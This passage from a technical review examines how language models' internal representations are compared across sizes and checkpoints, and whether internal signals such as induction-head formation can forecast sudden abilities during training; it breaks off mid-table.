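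4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

When a score is the best of many layer pairs, the correction uses the same shuffled order for every layer and selects the best pair again on each shuffle, so the threshold τ accounts for the chance increase from searching many pairs. In the invented example, where τ would be very close to the average chance score, the correction recovers the true value at both widths: (0.576 − 0.434)/(1 − 0.434) = 0.25 and (0.853 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804) = 0.25.

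Gröger and colleagues compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on 1,024 image–caption pairs. The models' widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number. Before calibration, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models was 0.86 for linear CKA and 0.85 for neighbor overlap. After calibration, it was 0.45 for linear CKA and 0.84 for neighbor overlap. For a version of CKA with a built-in bias correction, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. They concluded that models converge on local neighborhoods but not on global geometry.

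A correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but still positive, and the 204 comparisons reuse the same 29 models, so they provide less information than 204 independent comparisons would. All 204 pairs were still more alike than chance under both measures. For CKA, however, the growth in similarity with scale mostly disappeared, and forecasters need that trend.

### Structure or distance?

Unlike neighbor overlap, CKA uses all pairs of inputs, not just close ones, and depends on the size of the distances, not just their order. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separates these two differences. Its global measure uses each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common, regardless of the links'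 lengths.

On the same 204 pairs of models, the overlap between trees generally rose with model size after calibration, much as neighbor overlap did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across pairs. The researchers then gave each shared neighbor or link a weight of exp(−|ln d_A − ln d_B|/t), where d_A and d_B are its normalized lengths in the two models and t is a tolerance. A link that is 10% longer in one model counts for 0.91 when t is 1 and 0.39 when t is 0.1. At t = 0.1, neighbor overlap kept 39% of its original value and tree overlap kept 35%. The weights make some drop inevitable, so the more informative result is that the rise with model size also flattened as t shrank, for both scores. So You and colleagues argue that larger models increasingly agree on which inputs belong together but not on how far apart they are.

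In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the tree score is less global than it looks. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbor. If that link were missing, adding it would create a loop, and removing the input's other, longer link in that loop would make the tree shorter. About 88% of the links that two models' trees shared were nearest-neighbor links, so the score mostly measures the same thing as neighbor overlap with k = 1.

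Shi and colleagues also dispute that the CKA trend disappears after calibration. The calibration picks the best layer pair separately for the real and the shuffled data, so the threshold can come from different layers than the score. The threshold also rises with the number of dimensions that the activations effectively use. Across the four sizes of the LLaMA family, calibration changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop that Shi and colleagues could predict from the features of single models. When they compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end of the network, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

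Neighbor overlap can also depend on the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the 10 nearest neighbors are the closest 1%, but with 100,000 they are the closest 0.01%, which is a much finer test. Earlier work found that overlap collapses on large sets of inputs. Shi and colleagues trace this at least partly to keeping the number of neighbors (k) fixed as the number of inputs (n) grows. When they held k/n fixed instead, overlap stayed nearly stable in the vision–language settings they tested.

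### Similar models with different abilities

Forecasters mostly compare language models with each other, and the evidence for those comparisons is thinner. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares the internal states of 14 models for 75 behaviors. Neighbor overlap rose with the capability of the weaker model in each pair (rank correlation 0.40), while calibrated CKA did not (−0.38). Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all the pairwise distances in each model and correlates the two rankings, rose more clearly (0.68). RSA is a global measure, but it depends only on the order of the distances. The results support the view that models come to share this order before they share the distances themselves, although the test was small.

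High overall agreement can hide disagreement about close neighbors. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, modified RSA to give more weight to nearby sentences. Among 16 language models, the average score was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, 0.31 when each sentence's neighborhood covered 20% of the set, and 0.10 when it covered 0.5%. This doesn't contradict Gröger and colleagues, since Wu and Khosla measured the level of agreement and not how it changes with capability. But a probe or feature that relies on fine distinctions may not transfer between models, even if their overall score is high.

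CKA can also rise with the amount of training data, not just with width. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) studies models that were each trained on 5 to 1,000 megabytes of text in a single language. CKA between models trained on different languages rose with every increase in data, while shuffled baselines stayed near zero, so chance similarity can't explain the rise.

For forecasting, it matters more whether models with similar internals also have similar abilities. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) tests this by comparing Pythia, which uses attention, with Mamba and RWKV, which don't. All three model families were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. Neighbor overlap between families grew with model size, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts. But at about 2.8 billion parameters, the models differed sharply in recalling facts from early in a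 long passage. Pythia was right 34.5% of the time, Mamba 5% and RWKV never.

Across 74 pairs of models from different families, more similar pairs tended to have larger gaps in this ability (rank correlation 0.48, or 0.30 after controlling for size). The researchers had decided in advance that a significantly negative correlation would refute their claim. The result shows that two models can group inputs similarly while one lacks a mechanism for using them, so a similarity score can't be converted into a success rate without a separate test. Because the result comes from one retrieval task, it doesn't show that similarity is uninformative about every ability.

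### One list of features for many checkpoints

Similarity scores summarize a whole layer in one number. To follow a single feature despite superposition, researchers instead use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This small network learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each direction is a candidate feature, and its weight indicates how strongly that feature is present in the input.

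Training a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each checkpoint gives lists of features that don't match. Feature 512 in one list is unrelated to feature 512 in the next, and matching features by direction is unreliable because even two SAEs trained on the same model and data learn partly different features. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of features recurred between runs on Llama-3-8B. A feature missing from a later list may therefore still exist in the model.

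A crosscoder learns one list for several checkpoints at once. For checkpoint c with activations x_c, it computes

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c · x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c · f + b_c

The strengths f are common to all checkpoints, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each checkpoint has its own encoder E_c and its own decoder D_c, whose columns are the feature directions. Training minimizes

Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + Σ_c Σᵢ fᵢ · ‖D_c,i‖

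The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations, and the second is a penalty that keeps most feature strengths at zero. If feature i has a decoder length of 0.2 at an early checkpoint and 1.8 at a late one, the late checkpoint accounts for 90% of the total length, so the model probably acquired the feature between the two checkpoints.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied this to Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models of about a billion parameters, using lists of 16,384 features from the middle layer. They studied subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "the keys". Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. Decoder length shows whether a feature is present but not whether the task depends on it, so they also estimated how much setting each feature to zero would weaken the model's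 preference for the correct word. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of that effect.

| Pythia feature | Share of effect at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Many early features responded to particular word pieces, and many later ones to grammatical categories. The shares are relative, so a feature's share can reach 0.99 even if its effect is tiny, as long as it had almost no effect before. Rebuilding the activations with the crosscoder usually raised the loss by less than 0.2. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model's loss fell by only 0.18 between steps 2,000 and 3,000, so that increase isn't negligible.

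The common list also depends on which checkpoints go into it. Bayazit and colleagues chose theirs from completed runs, by looking for jumps in accuracy and shifts in activations, and they included the final checkpoint. During a live run, a forecaster could fit a crosscoder only to the checkpoints saved so far. Refitting it after each new checkpoint would produce a new list and bring back the matching problem.

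He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, fitted a crosscoder to weights instead of activations. They used 32 checkpoints of the readout, the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for each token. They first centered and scaled the matrix at every checkpoint, because otherwise general growth in the weights would look like growth in every feature. They also divided each feature's decoder lengths by that feature's maximum, because doubling a feature's strengths and halving its decoder lengths gives the same reconstruction. This means only the shape of a feature's decoder-length curve over training is meaningful, not its height.

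This allows a limited comparison between models. The features listed for different Pythia sizes don't correspond, but in all three sizes the readout changed most between step 512 and about step 1,600.

### Unstable features and very large activations

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models the most important features were less likely than random ones to be found again, though they ought to be the easiest to find. They trained SAEs on ten models with different random seeds and ranked each feature by how much the loss rose when they removed it. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 features picked at random.

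A handful of extremely large activation values carry little information about the input but make one direction account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct this direction with one feature or with many overlapping features whose errors cancel, and each training run learns a different set. Removing one of the overlapping features breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so that feature looks important.

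The same direction makes poor reconstruction look accurate. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE explained 99.96% of the variance, but the dominant direction alone held about 99.89%. All other directions together held 0.11%, and the unexplained 0.04% is about a third of that. Linear CKA should have the same weakness, because it gives more weight to directions with more variance. If one direction holds 96% of the variance in both models, CKA is almost entirely the squared correlation between those two directions.

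Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across the whole list, only 44–68% of features recurred even with this correction. In SAEs that penalize the total strength of the features, as the crosscoder of Bayazit and colleagues does, the top features recurred at least 95% of the time even without the correction. That is reassuring for Bayazit and colleagues' results, though Delisle and Tan tested SAEs, not crosscoders.

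### What can be compared with what

| Measurement | Checkpoints of one run | Sizes within a family | Different families | What to hold fixed or correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention or effect of one head | Yes | No | No | The rule for finding the head |
| Crosscoder feature | Yes, for checkpoints in the fit | Dates only | Dates only | Center and scale each checkpoint, remove the dominant direction, divide by the feature's maximum |
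| LLC or Fisher trace | Yes | Doubtful | No | Sampler settings and units |
| Probe error | Yes | Yes | Only with separate constants | Inputs, labels and type of probe |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Subtract the shuffled score, choose layers in advance |
| Neighbor overlap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Subtract k/(n−1), keep k and n the same |

When the data contains groups, such as several inputs from one document, Gröger and colleagues also recommend keeping the groups intact when shuffling, because treating related inputs as independent makes the threshold unreliable.

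Models in the same family share training text, a tokenizer and a training recipe, so they resemble each other for reasons unrelated to scale. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) therefore drops all same-family pairs. It rescales neighbor overlap to (m − κ)/(1 − κ), where m is the raw overlap and κ = k/(n−1) is the chance level, then fits the result against the pair's average log parameter count, with a separate intercept for each pair of families. The intercepts are estimated from existing models, so this kind of fit could forecast overlap for a larger member of a known family but not for the first model of a new one.

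## What changes inside a model when an ability appears suddenly?

Induction heads are the best-studied internal change that arrives together with a new ability. These attention heads copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and they form abruptly, early in training, in transformers of very different sizes. A particular head in one model has no counterpart at the same position in another, but researchers can find induction heads by running the same test on every head in both. It is harder to show that induction heads form before the ability appears.

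### How an induction head copies

A head divides its attention among the tokens so far by comparing a query computed at the current token with a key computed at each of them. Tokens whose keys match the query better get a larger share.

Copying takes two heads in different layers. Suppose that the text so far is "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs", with one token per word.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and adds a record of that token to the residual stream. At "Dursley", the residual stream now includes the information that the preceding token was "Mrs".
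2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at the second "Mrs". The query matches positions whose preceding token was "Mrs", so the head attends to "Dursley".
3. The head copies the token it attends to, which raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token.

An induction head needs more than one layer, because a first-layer key at "Dursley" contains nothing about the word before it. This kind of copying works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, searched for these heads by giving models a random sequence twice. They checked which heads attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time, and copied it. Copying can also make predictions worse. Once the heads had formed, the models got worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs" in a passage where both earlier uses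 of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

### One window in many models

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. In models with two or more layers, the gain rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A gain of 0.4 means the typical probability assigned to the correct token is about 1.5 times higher at the 500th token than at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed its only bump of the run, a small one.

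"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested whether induction heads cause the sudden improvement in models' use of context. The experiment changed the architecture so that each key could blend in the key of the preceding token, which made a previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models, which otherwise hardly gained from context, then did so, and deeper models gained earlier in training. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the gain from context.

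The evidence from Olsson and colleagues is weaker for their largest models, which had no removal experiments and only about 15 checkpoints each, too few to tell whether the induction heads or the gain came first. They also suggest that both might follow from something else, such as the model learning to pass information between layers. Hoogland and colleagues saw an early sign consistent with this in their two-layer model, where the future induction heads began to share part of the residual stream.

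Their test also covers only part of the ability to copy. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found other induction heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens and matter for tasks such as translating a word. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. A test on random tokens may miss the word-level heads.

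### Progress behind a flat score

Toy problems give the clearest evidence that a model changes internally before its behavior visibly changes. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a task that Michaud and colleagues later used, in which the network must tell whether the sum of a few binary digits is odd or even without being told which digits matter. Accuracy stays at chance for a long time and then jumps. Their analysis showed that the gradient is slightly larger for the relevant digits from the start, so the network's weights on them grow steadily while the loss and accuracy stay flat. The network therefore isn't finding the right digits by random search, although the sudden jump makes it look that way.

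Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but succeeds on new ones only much later. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They found that the trained network represents numbers as sines and cosines at a few frequencies and adds them with trigonometric identities. When they computed the loss using only those frequencies in the network's output, it began to fall well before performance on new examples improved. The network was building a general method while memorized answers still dominated its output, and performance on new examples jumped when training removed the memorized part.

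Two things limit what forecasters can learn from this. First, Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to keep because they had analyzed the finished network. Second, in grokking the training loss has already converged when the ability appears, whereas in the abrupt learning found in language models the training loss drops, so there may be no older solution hiding a new one.

### The same model trained ten times

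Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for sudden abilities in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs at each size that started from different random weights. They tested each ability with a single prompt and counted it as present when the model's top prediction was the right token. They dated its arrival to the midpoint between the first checkpoint that passed and the one before it.

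| Ability | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | Finish the second copy of a string of digits | Some small models never learned it; all ten did at 160 and 410 million parameters |
| In-context repetition | Complete "atten" with "tion" after the word has appeared before | Arrived early, even in small models |
| Pattern completion | Give the next number in a numbered list | Arrived earlier in larger models |
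| Choosing the right name | Predict "Mary" and not "John" | Often missing in models around the size of GPT-2 Small |

Models of the same size acquired the same ability at very different training steps in different runs, and larger models acquired it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token also stayed close to zero and then jumped, so the sudden change is not only a result of scoring the model's top prediction. But most Pythia checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so a rise spread over several hundred steps would look sudden.

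The result on names comes from a stricter test than Dahiya and Blondin's, which may explain its apparent conflict with their finding that the 160-million-parameter model ends near perfect accuracy. Their test only requires the model to rank "Mary" above "John", while this one requires it to rank "Mary" above every other token in the vocabulary. Baherwani and colleagues used one prompt for each task because they found that different prompts began to work at different times, even within one task and one run. Each date therefore shows when the model began to succeed on a particular prompt more than when it gained a general skill.

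When an ability appears also depends on what the model has trained on. In a small experiment with four seeds at 160 million parameters, a short period of training on synthetic sequences tended to make in-context repetition, but not pattern completion, appear earlier.

### All or nothing

Ten training runs can show that outcomes vary, but they are too few to show how the outcomes are distributed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums, with 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could do the 40-digit sums and one that could not, with few in between.

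As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. If that share goes from 30% to 45% to 60% over three sizes, the most common result changes between the last two, even though the share rises by the same amount at each step. Someone who trains one model per size may see a leap that is partly luck. There was also a real threshold at a smaller size, since models with one layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, and successful runs first appeared at three layers.

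Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of two Qwen2.5 models to random weights, then continued training each model in 80 separate runs. The training text mixed news with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, some runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model had not relearned the answer format and scored near 0%, while the rest scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 25% or higher.

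Scoring the models by loss instead of accuracy still separated them into groups, so a strict pass mark doesn't explain the groups. But the distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak, so a forecaster could not have used a run's training loss to tell which group it would join.

### Why timing varies in one study and not in another

In Wang and colleagues' single-token examples, by contrast, the loss on a given token fell at a similar time in three runs with different seeds. These are representative cases, not a measurement over all tokens. Their closest measurement compares two models trained on different mixtures of easy and hard arithmetic. Among the 5,955 examples that both models learned, the order of learning correlated at 0.87, with looser agreement on examples learned late. So the broad order of learning may be fairly reproducible even when the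 timing of one late skill isn't.

Model size probably explains part of the conflict, because Wang and colleagues analyzed training steps in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each attention head searches for useful patterns independently, so a model with more heads finds them sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that each head has a 0.05% chance of finding a certain pattern in any 1,000 steps. The smallest Pythia model has 24 heads, so it would take 83,000 steps on average to find the pattern, and 18% of its runs would finish without the ability. The 410-million-parameter model has 384 heads and would take about 5,000 steps. The standard deviation of the waiting time equals its average in this kind of search, so the times at which the larger model's runs gained the ability would also be much closer together. On a plot of the full training run, they could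 seem to gain it simultaneously.

How closely seeds agree also depends on the task. Many tokens in ordinary text depend on common patterns, and frequent examples push every seed in the same direction, whereas copying a digit from the right place in a string requires a head to pick out one token among many. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five Pythia seeds at each model size. The seeds were most alike around step 256, when they mainly reproduced word frequencies. They diverged until about step 2,000 as they began to use context, then slowly converged again from around the time that induction heads formed. Larger models converged faster, and the seeds of the smallest model ended about as far apart as they had begun. The seeds agreed well on frequent words and poorly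 on rare ones, where the final models differed more than they had before training.

Larger models do not always vary less across seeds, though. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. On sentences that tell the two rules apart, models with three layers mostly scored around 70%. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule perfectly. Size seems to reduce variation more reliably when the data allow only one solution than when they allow several. Testing Baherwani and colleagues' prompts on ten seeds of a 1.5-billion-parameter model would show how much of the conflict comes from size alone.

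### Moving an attention pattern back one checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues also tested what the models lacked just before an ability appeared. A head's output is S·V, where V holds the information available at each token and S holds the share of attention each token gets. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that had the ability and recorded S for every head. They then ran it through the preceding checkpoint and replaced one head's S with the later version, leaving V and all the weights unchanged. This changes where the head attends but not the information available at each token.

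They ranked the heads by how much replacing each one's attention pattern raised the probability of the right token, after leaving out heads that had only shifted attention to the first token of the text. Replacing the patterns of the top 16 heads closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints, and replacing fewer closed less of it. On the copying task, two of these heads had changed from nearly even attention to the two patterns of an induction circuit, one attending to the previous token and the other to the token to copy. On the name task, one head had moved its attention from "John" to "Mary".

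The rest of the network at the earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the right attention pattern. Learning where to attend was the bottleneck, at least over that one interval. Baherwani and colleagues chose and tested the heads on the same prompt, which probably overstates the result somewhat. When they repeated the ranking on other copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter model, two prompts shared about 6 of their top 16 heads on average, several times more than chance, but only 2 in one run.

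The researchers found the same bottleneck in tasks whose correct pattern they knew in advance. In one, a small transformer saw a string of 16 digits and had to give 16 outputs, each saying whether the sum of a different fixed set of those digits was odd or even. With three digits in each set, the loss stayed flat and then dropped in steps. At one of these drops, two attention heads had learned to attend to the right digits for one output. With eight digits in each set, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned the task in under 1,000 when the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores for the right digits. There are 560 ways to choose 3 digits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose 8, which may be why intermediate numbers of digits were hardest.

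### Could a forecaster see the pattern coming?

The patching test needs a checkpoint that already has the ability, both to supply the new attention pattern and to choose the heads, so a forecaster can't use it in the middle of the training run.

The heads' own attention gave little warning either. On the copying task, both heads still had nearly even attention one checkpoint before the ability appeared. On the binary-digit task, the two heads' attention sharpened in the same short window as the loss dropped. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) looked at a different skill, telling apart the senses of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia's 14-million and 410-million-parameter models, certain heads attended more to the clarifying word as performance improved, and disabling those heads made performance worse. Rivière and Trott chose the heads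 by how well their attention matched performance over the same checkpoints, so the match can't show that attention changed first.

If heads search at random during the plateau, a run that has failed for 100,000 steps is no closer to success than it was at step 10,000, and no internal measurement could give a warning. If training instead builds up the right pattern gradually, as Barak and colleagues found for their puzzles, there is progress to measure before the ability appears.

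The way heads compute attention could make gradual growth look sudden. A head turns its scores into shares through the softmax function. If one token scores x higher than the other n − 1 tokens, which all score the same, its share is

eˣ / (eˣ + n − 1)

| Score advantage, x | Share among 16 tokens | Share among 2,048 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 78% | 3% |
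| 6 | 96% | 16% |
| 8 | 99.5% | 59% |

In a long text, the raw score can rise halfway to 8 while the share of attention stays at 3% or less. The attention map would then look flat before a jump, with a longer plateau in longer texts, which Baherwani and colleagues did observe in other synthetic tasks. They reported attention after the softmax, so their maps can't show whether the raw scores had been growing. Comparing raw scores across closely spaced checkpoints would show whether training found the pattern in these heads by random search or built it up gradually.

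A forecaster would still need to know which score to watch. For copying, the required pattern is known before training starts, so a forecaster could impose it on each new checkpoint and test whether the rest of the network can use it, without waiting for a later checkpoint. Baherwani and colleagues imposed known patterns only in their synthetic tasks, and they patched the Pythia models only one checkpoint back. Their results therefore don't show how far in advance of an ability the rest of the network becomes ready, or whether that interval is similar across runs.

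## Have forecasts from internal signals been tested on saved training runs?

To learn whether the interval between the internal change and the ability is similar across runs, researchers need several runs that differ only by chance, with checkpoints saved often enough to show the two appearing at different times. They can then backtest a warning rule by applying it only to checkpoints from before the ability appeared. Public checkpoint collections seldom meet both conditions, so the most detailed backtest uses small models that its author trained for the purpose.

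### What the public checkpoints offer

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with two models at each size. One was trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. Models trained on the same dataset saw the same text, about 300 billion tokens, in the same order. Each combination of size and data has only one run, so researchers can't use Pythia to measure how much the random starting weights affect when an ability appears.

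To measure that, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs to Pythia's original one at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, making ten per size. The new runs varied both the starting weights and the order of the training text, and saved checkpoints at the same 154 steps as Pythia.

The gaps between checkpoints matter most early in training. One Pythia step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. The checkpoint at step 512 comes after 1.07 billion tokens, and the next one, at step 1,000, after 2.1 billion. Copying appears roughly between these two checkpoints, so ten seeds that learned to copy at different steps could all seem to learn it at the same time. The gaps matter less for abilities that appear later and at widely different steps, such as those that Baherwani and colleagues dated.

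The sets of training runs with more closely spaced checkpoints are small. Van der Wal and colleagues list an earlier set of ten GPT-2 runs with 600 checkpoints each, but it covers only two model sizes. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, retrained the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps through one transition, because the public checkpoints were too far apart to show when it happened.

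Ai2's OLMo models have a different architecture, tokenizer and training text, so a rule that works only on Pythia should fail on them. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) did not use the original OLMo in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* because its first checkpoint comes after about 4 billion tokens, probably too late to catch induction heads forming. Ai2 later released OLMo-2 and OLMo-3. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed OLMo-2 at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Wu and Wei probed OLMo-3 at two sizes.

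Some of the public files are also wrong. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) compared digital fingerprints of the weight files and found a fault in a widely copied release of Pythia-2.8B. Xun describes the fault in two ways. In one description, checkpoints with different labels have identical weights. In the other, files for the standard model are copies of the model trained on deduplicated data at the same step. The first fault would make every internal measurement stay constant and then jump where the copies end, which would look like an ability appearing suddenly, and the second would make one run count as two.

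Li's *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* (2026) concludes from a series of retraining experiments that the deduplicated 2.8-billion-parameter model was probably trained on the standard Pile instead of the deduplicated version. In *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*, the Hugging Face user yumpus listed the step-116,000 checkpoint of Pythia-1B and at least eight checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model as missing, though later uploads may have fixed this. Anyone who backtests on these files should compare their fingerprints first, which takes little effort.

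### A forecast from the training settings

An internal signal has to compete with forecasts that need no access to the model at all. For induction heads, Aoyama and colleagues found a formula that uses only two training settings. They trained two-layer models with 50 million parameters and some larger ones, each on a billion tokens. The batch size ranged from 4 to 512 sequences, and the context size (tokens per sequence) from 4 to 2,048. They scored every head on Olsson and colleagues' test with a repeated random sequence, and dated the start of the rise in the best score. The fitted formula is

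N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

where N is the number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form, B is the batch size and C is the context size. The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives 46 million tokens, or about 2,800 steps. Doubling the batch size raises the number of tokens by 55% but cuts the number of steps by 23%.

Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 for models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, including Pythia. Model size did not significantly improve the predictions. In six settings, each run with three seeds, the heads formed at similar times across seeds.

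The statistics of the text mattered in a different way. When Aoyama and colleagues raised the share of passages with repeated word pairs, the heads became stronger, but the date at which they formed didn't change significantly. To find out when they form at all, the researchers trained 60 models on generated text and varied two quantities. Frequency is how often a token that has already appeared comes up again, and reliability is how often the same token then follows it. The boundary that they fitted is

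reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378)

If 50% of tokens are such repeats, the same token has to follow again about 20% of the time for induction heads to form. If 1% are, it has to follow again about 89% of the time. A forecaster who knows the text can therefore judge whether induction heads will form, and can then estimate roughly when from the settings.

The formula gives the same date for all runs with the same settings, so it can't predict which of ten seeds will learn to copy first. An internal signal might help with that.

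### Which comes first in the public models?

An induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so the earlier head is an obvious candidate for a warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested it on public checkpoints and then on new runs. The alarm goes off when the previous-token score, which tracks how strongly an early-layer head attends to the preceding token, reaches 0.10. The ability counts as present when the copy advantage, a measure of how much repetition helps the model to predict a random sequence, reaches 2 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, and a gain of 2 multiplies the typical probability of the right token by about 7.)

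| Model family | Checkpoint with the alarm but not the ability | Previous-token score | Copy advantage | Ability present by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 1.07 billion tokens | 0.37 | 0.02 | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 | 12 billion |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 | 21 billion |

The previous-token head came first in all seven models that Howe examined, which Howe calls "suites". Five are Pythia models and one is from each of two OLMo generations, so the result covers three model families. Howe fixed the thresholds and predictions for the OLMo models before looking at them.

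The order is convincing, but the size of the lead is mostly unknown. OLMo-2 could have learned to copy at any point between 1 billion and 21 billion tokens. The five Pythia models all learned it in the same interval between checkpoints, so together they reveal little more about timing than one of them would. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) puts the formation of induction heads in Pythia-1B at about 6 billion tokens, but it uses only ten checkpoints per model and warns that more closely spaced checkpoints might show two events instead of one.

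These checkpoints also allow a rough check of the settings formula. For Pythia's batch and context size, it predicts about 820 million tokens, or step 390. Howe found almost no induction at step 512, so the formula's prediction was too early by roughly 30% or more. A formula can have a high correlation over such a wide range of settings and still miss by this much.

Howe also tried a rule that raises the alarm when the training loss falls below a threshold, and chose the best threshold with hindsight. The previous-token head still raised the alarm earlier in four of the five Pythia models. Howe had registered a prediction that the head's lead would be smaller and that the loss would perform worse, and both parts were wrong.

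### Thirty runs with the same settings

Howe then trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different seeds on an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it. Passages repeat at varying distances, so a model can't copy by learning a fixed position. The models learned to copy between training steps 5,650 and 7,400.

The step at which the previous-token score reached 0.10 had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the step at which copying appeared (95% interval 0.911 to 0.995). The score reached 0.10 a median of 975 steps before copying appeared, or about 15% of the steps from the start of training to the appearance of copying. The best loss threshold, again chosen with hindsight, ranked the runs equally well. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run the loss reached it 25 steps too late, so the loss was in effect detecting the change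 as it happened.

Howe had registered rank correlation as the measure for this comparison, and the internal signal showed no advantage by that measure. In the preprint, Howe reports this as a failed prediction and argues that correlation and lead time should always be reported together. That seems right, but the internal signal's main advantage is in lead time, which Howe emphasized after seeing the result.

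The models' early behavior did not help predict when the jump would happen. Copying improved slightly beforehand, but the timing of that improvement was unrelated to the timing of the jump (−0.03).

Howe turned the alarm into a forecast by using the errors on 15 of the runs to set the width of an interval that should contain 90% of outcomes. The interval was 300 steps wide and contained the outcomes of all 15 other runs. An interval based only on the range of the 30 finished runs would have been 1,750 steps wide, so the alarm made the forecast almost six times narrower. The absolute gain is smaller than the correlation suggests, because the slowest run took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. Guessing step 6,525 for every run would have been wrong by at most 875 steps.

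The rule is that copying will appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. Howe next froze the rule and applied it once to new runs with different settings.

| Test | What changed | Runs inside the interval | Rank correlation | Median lead | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
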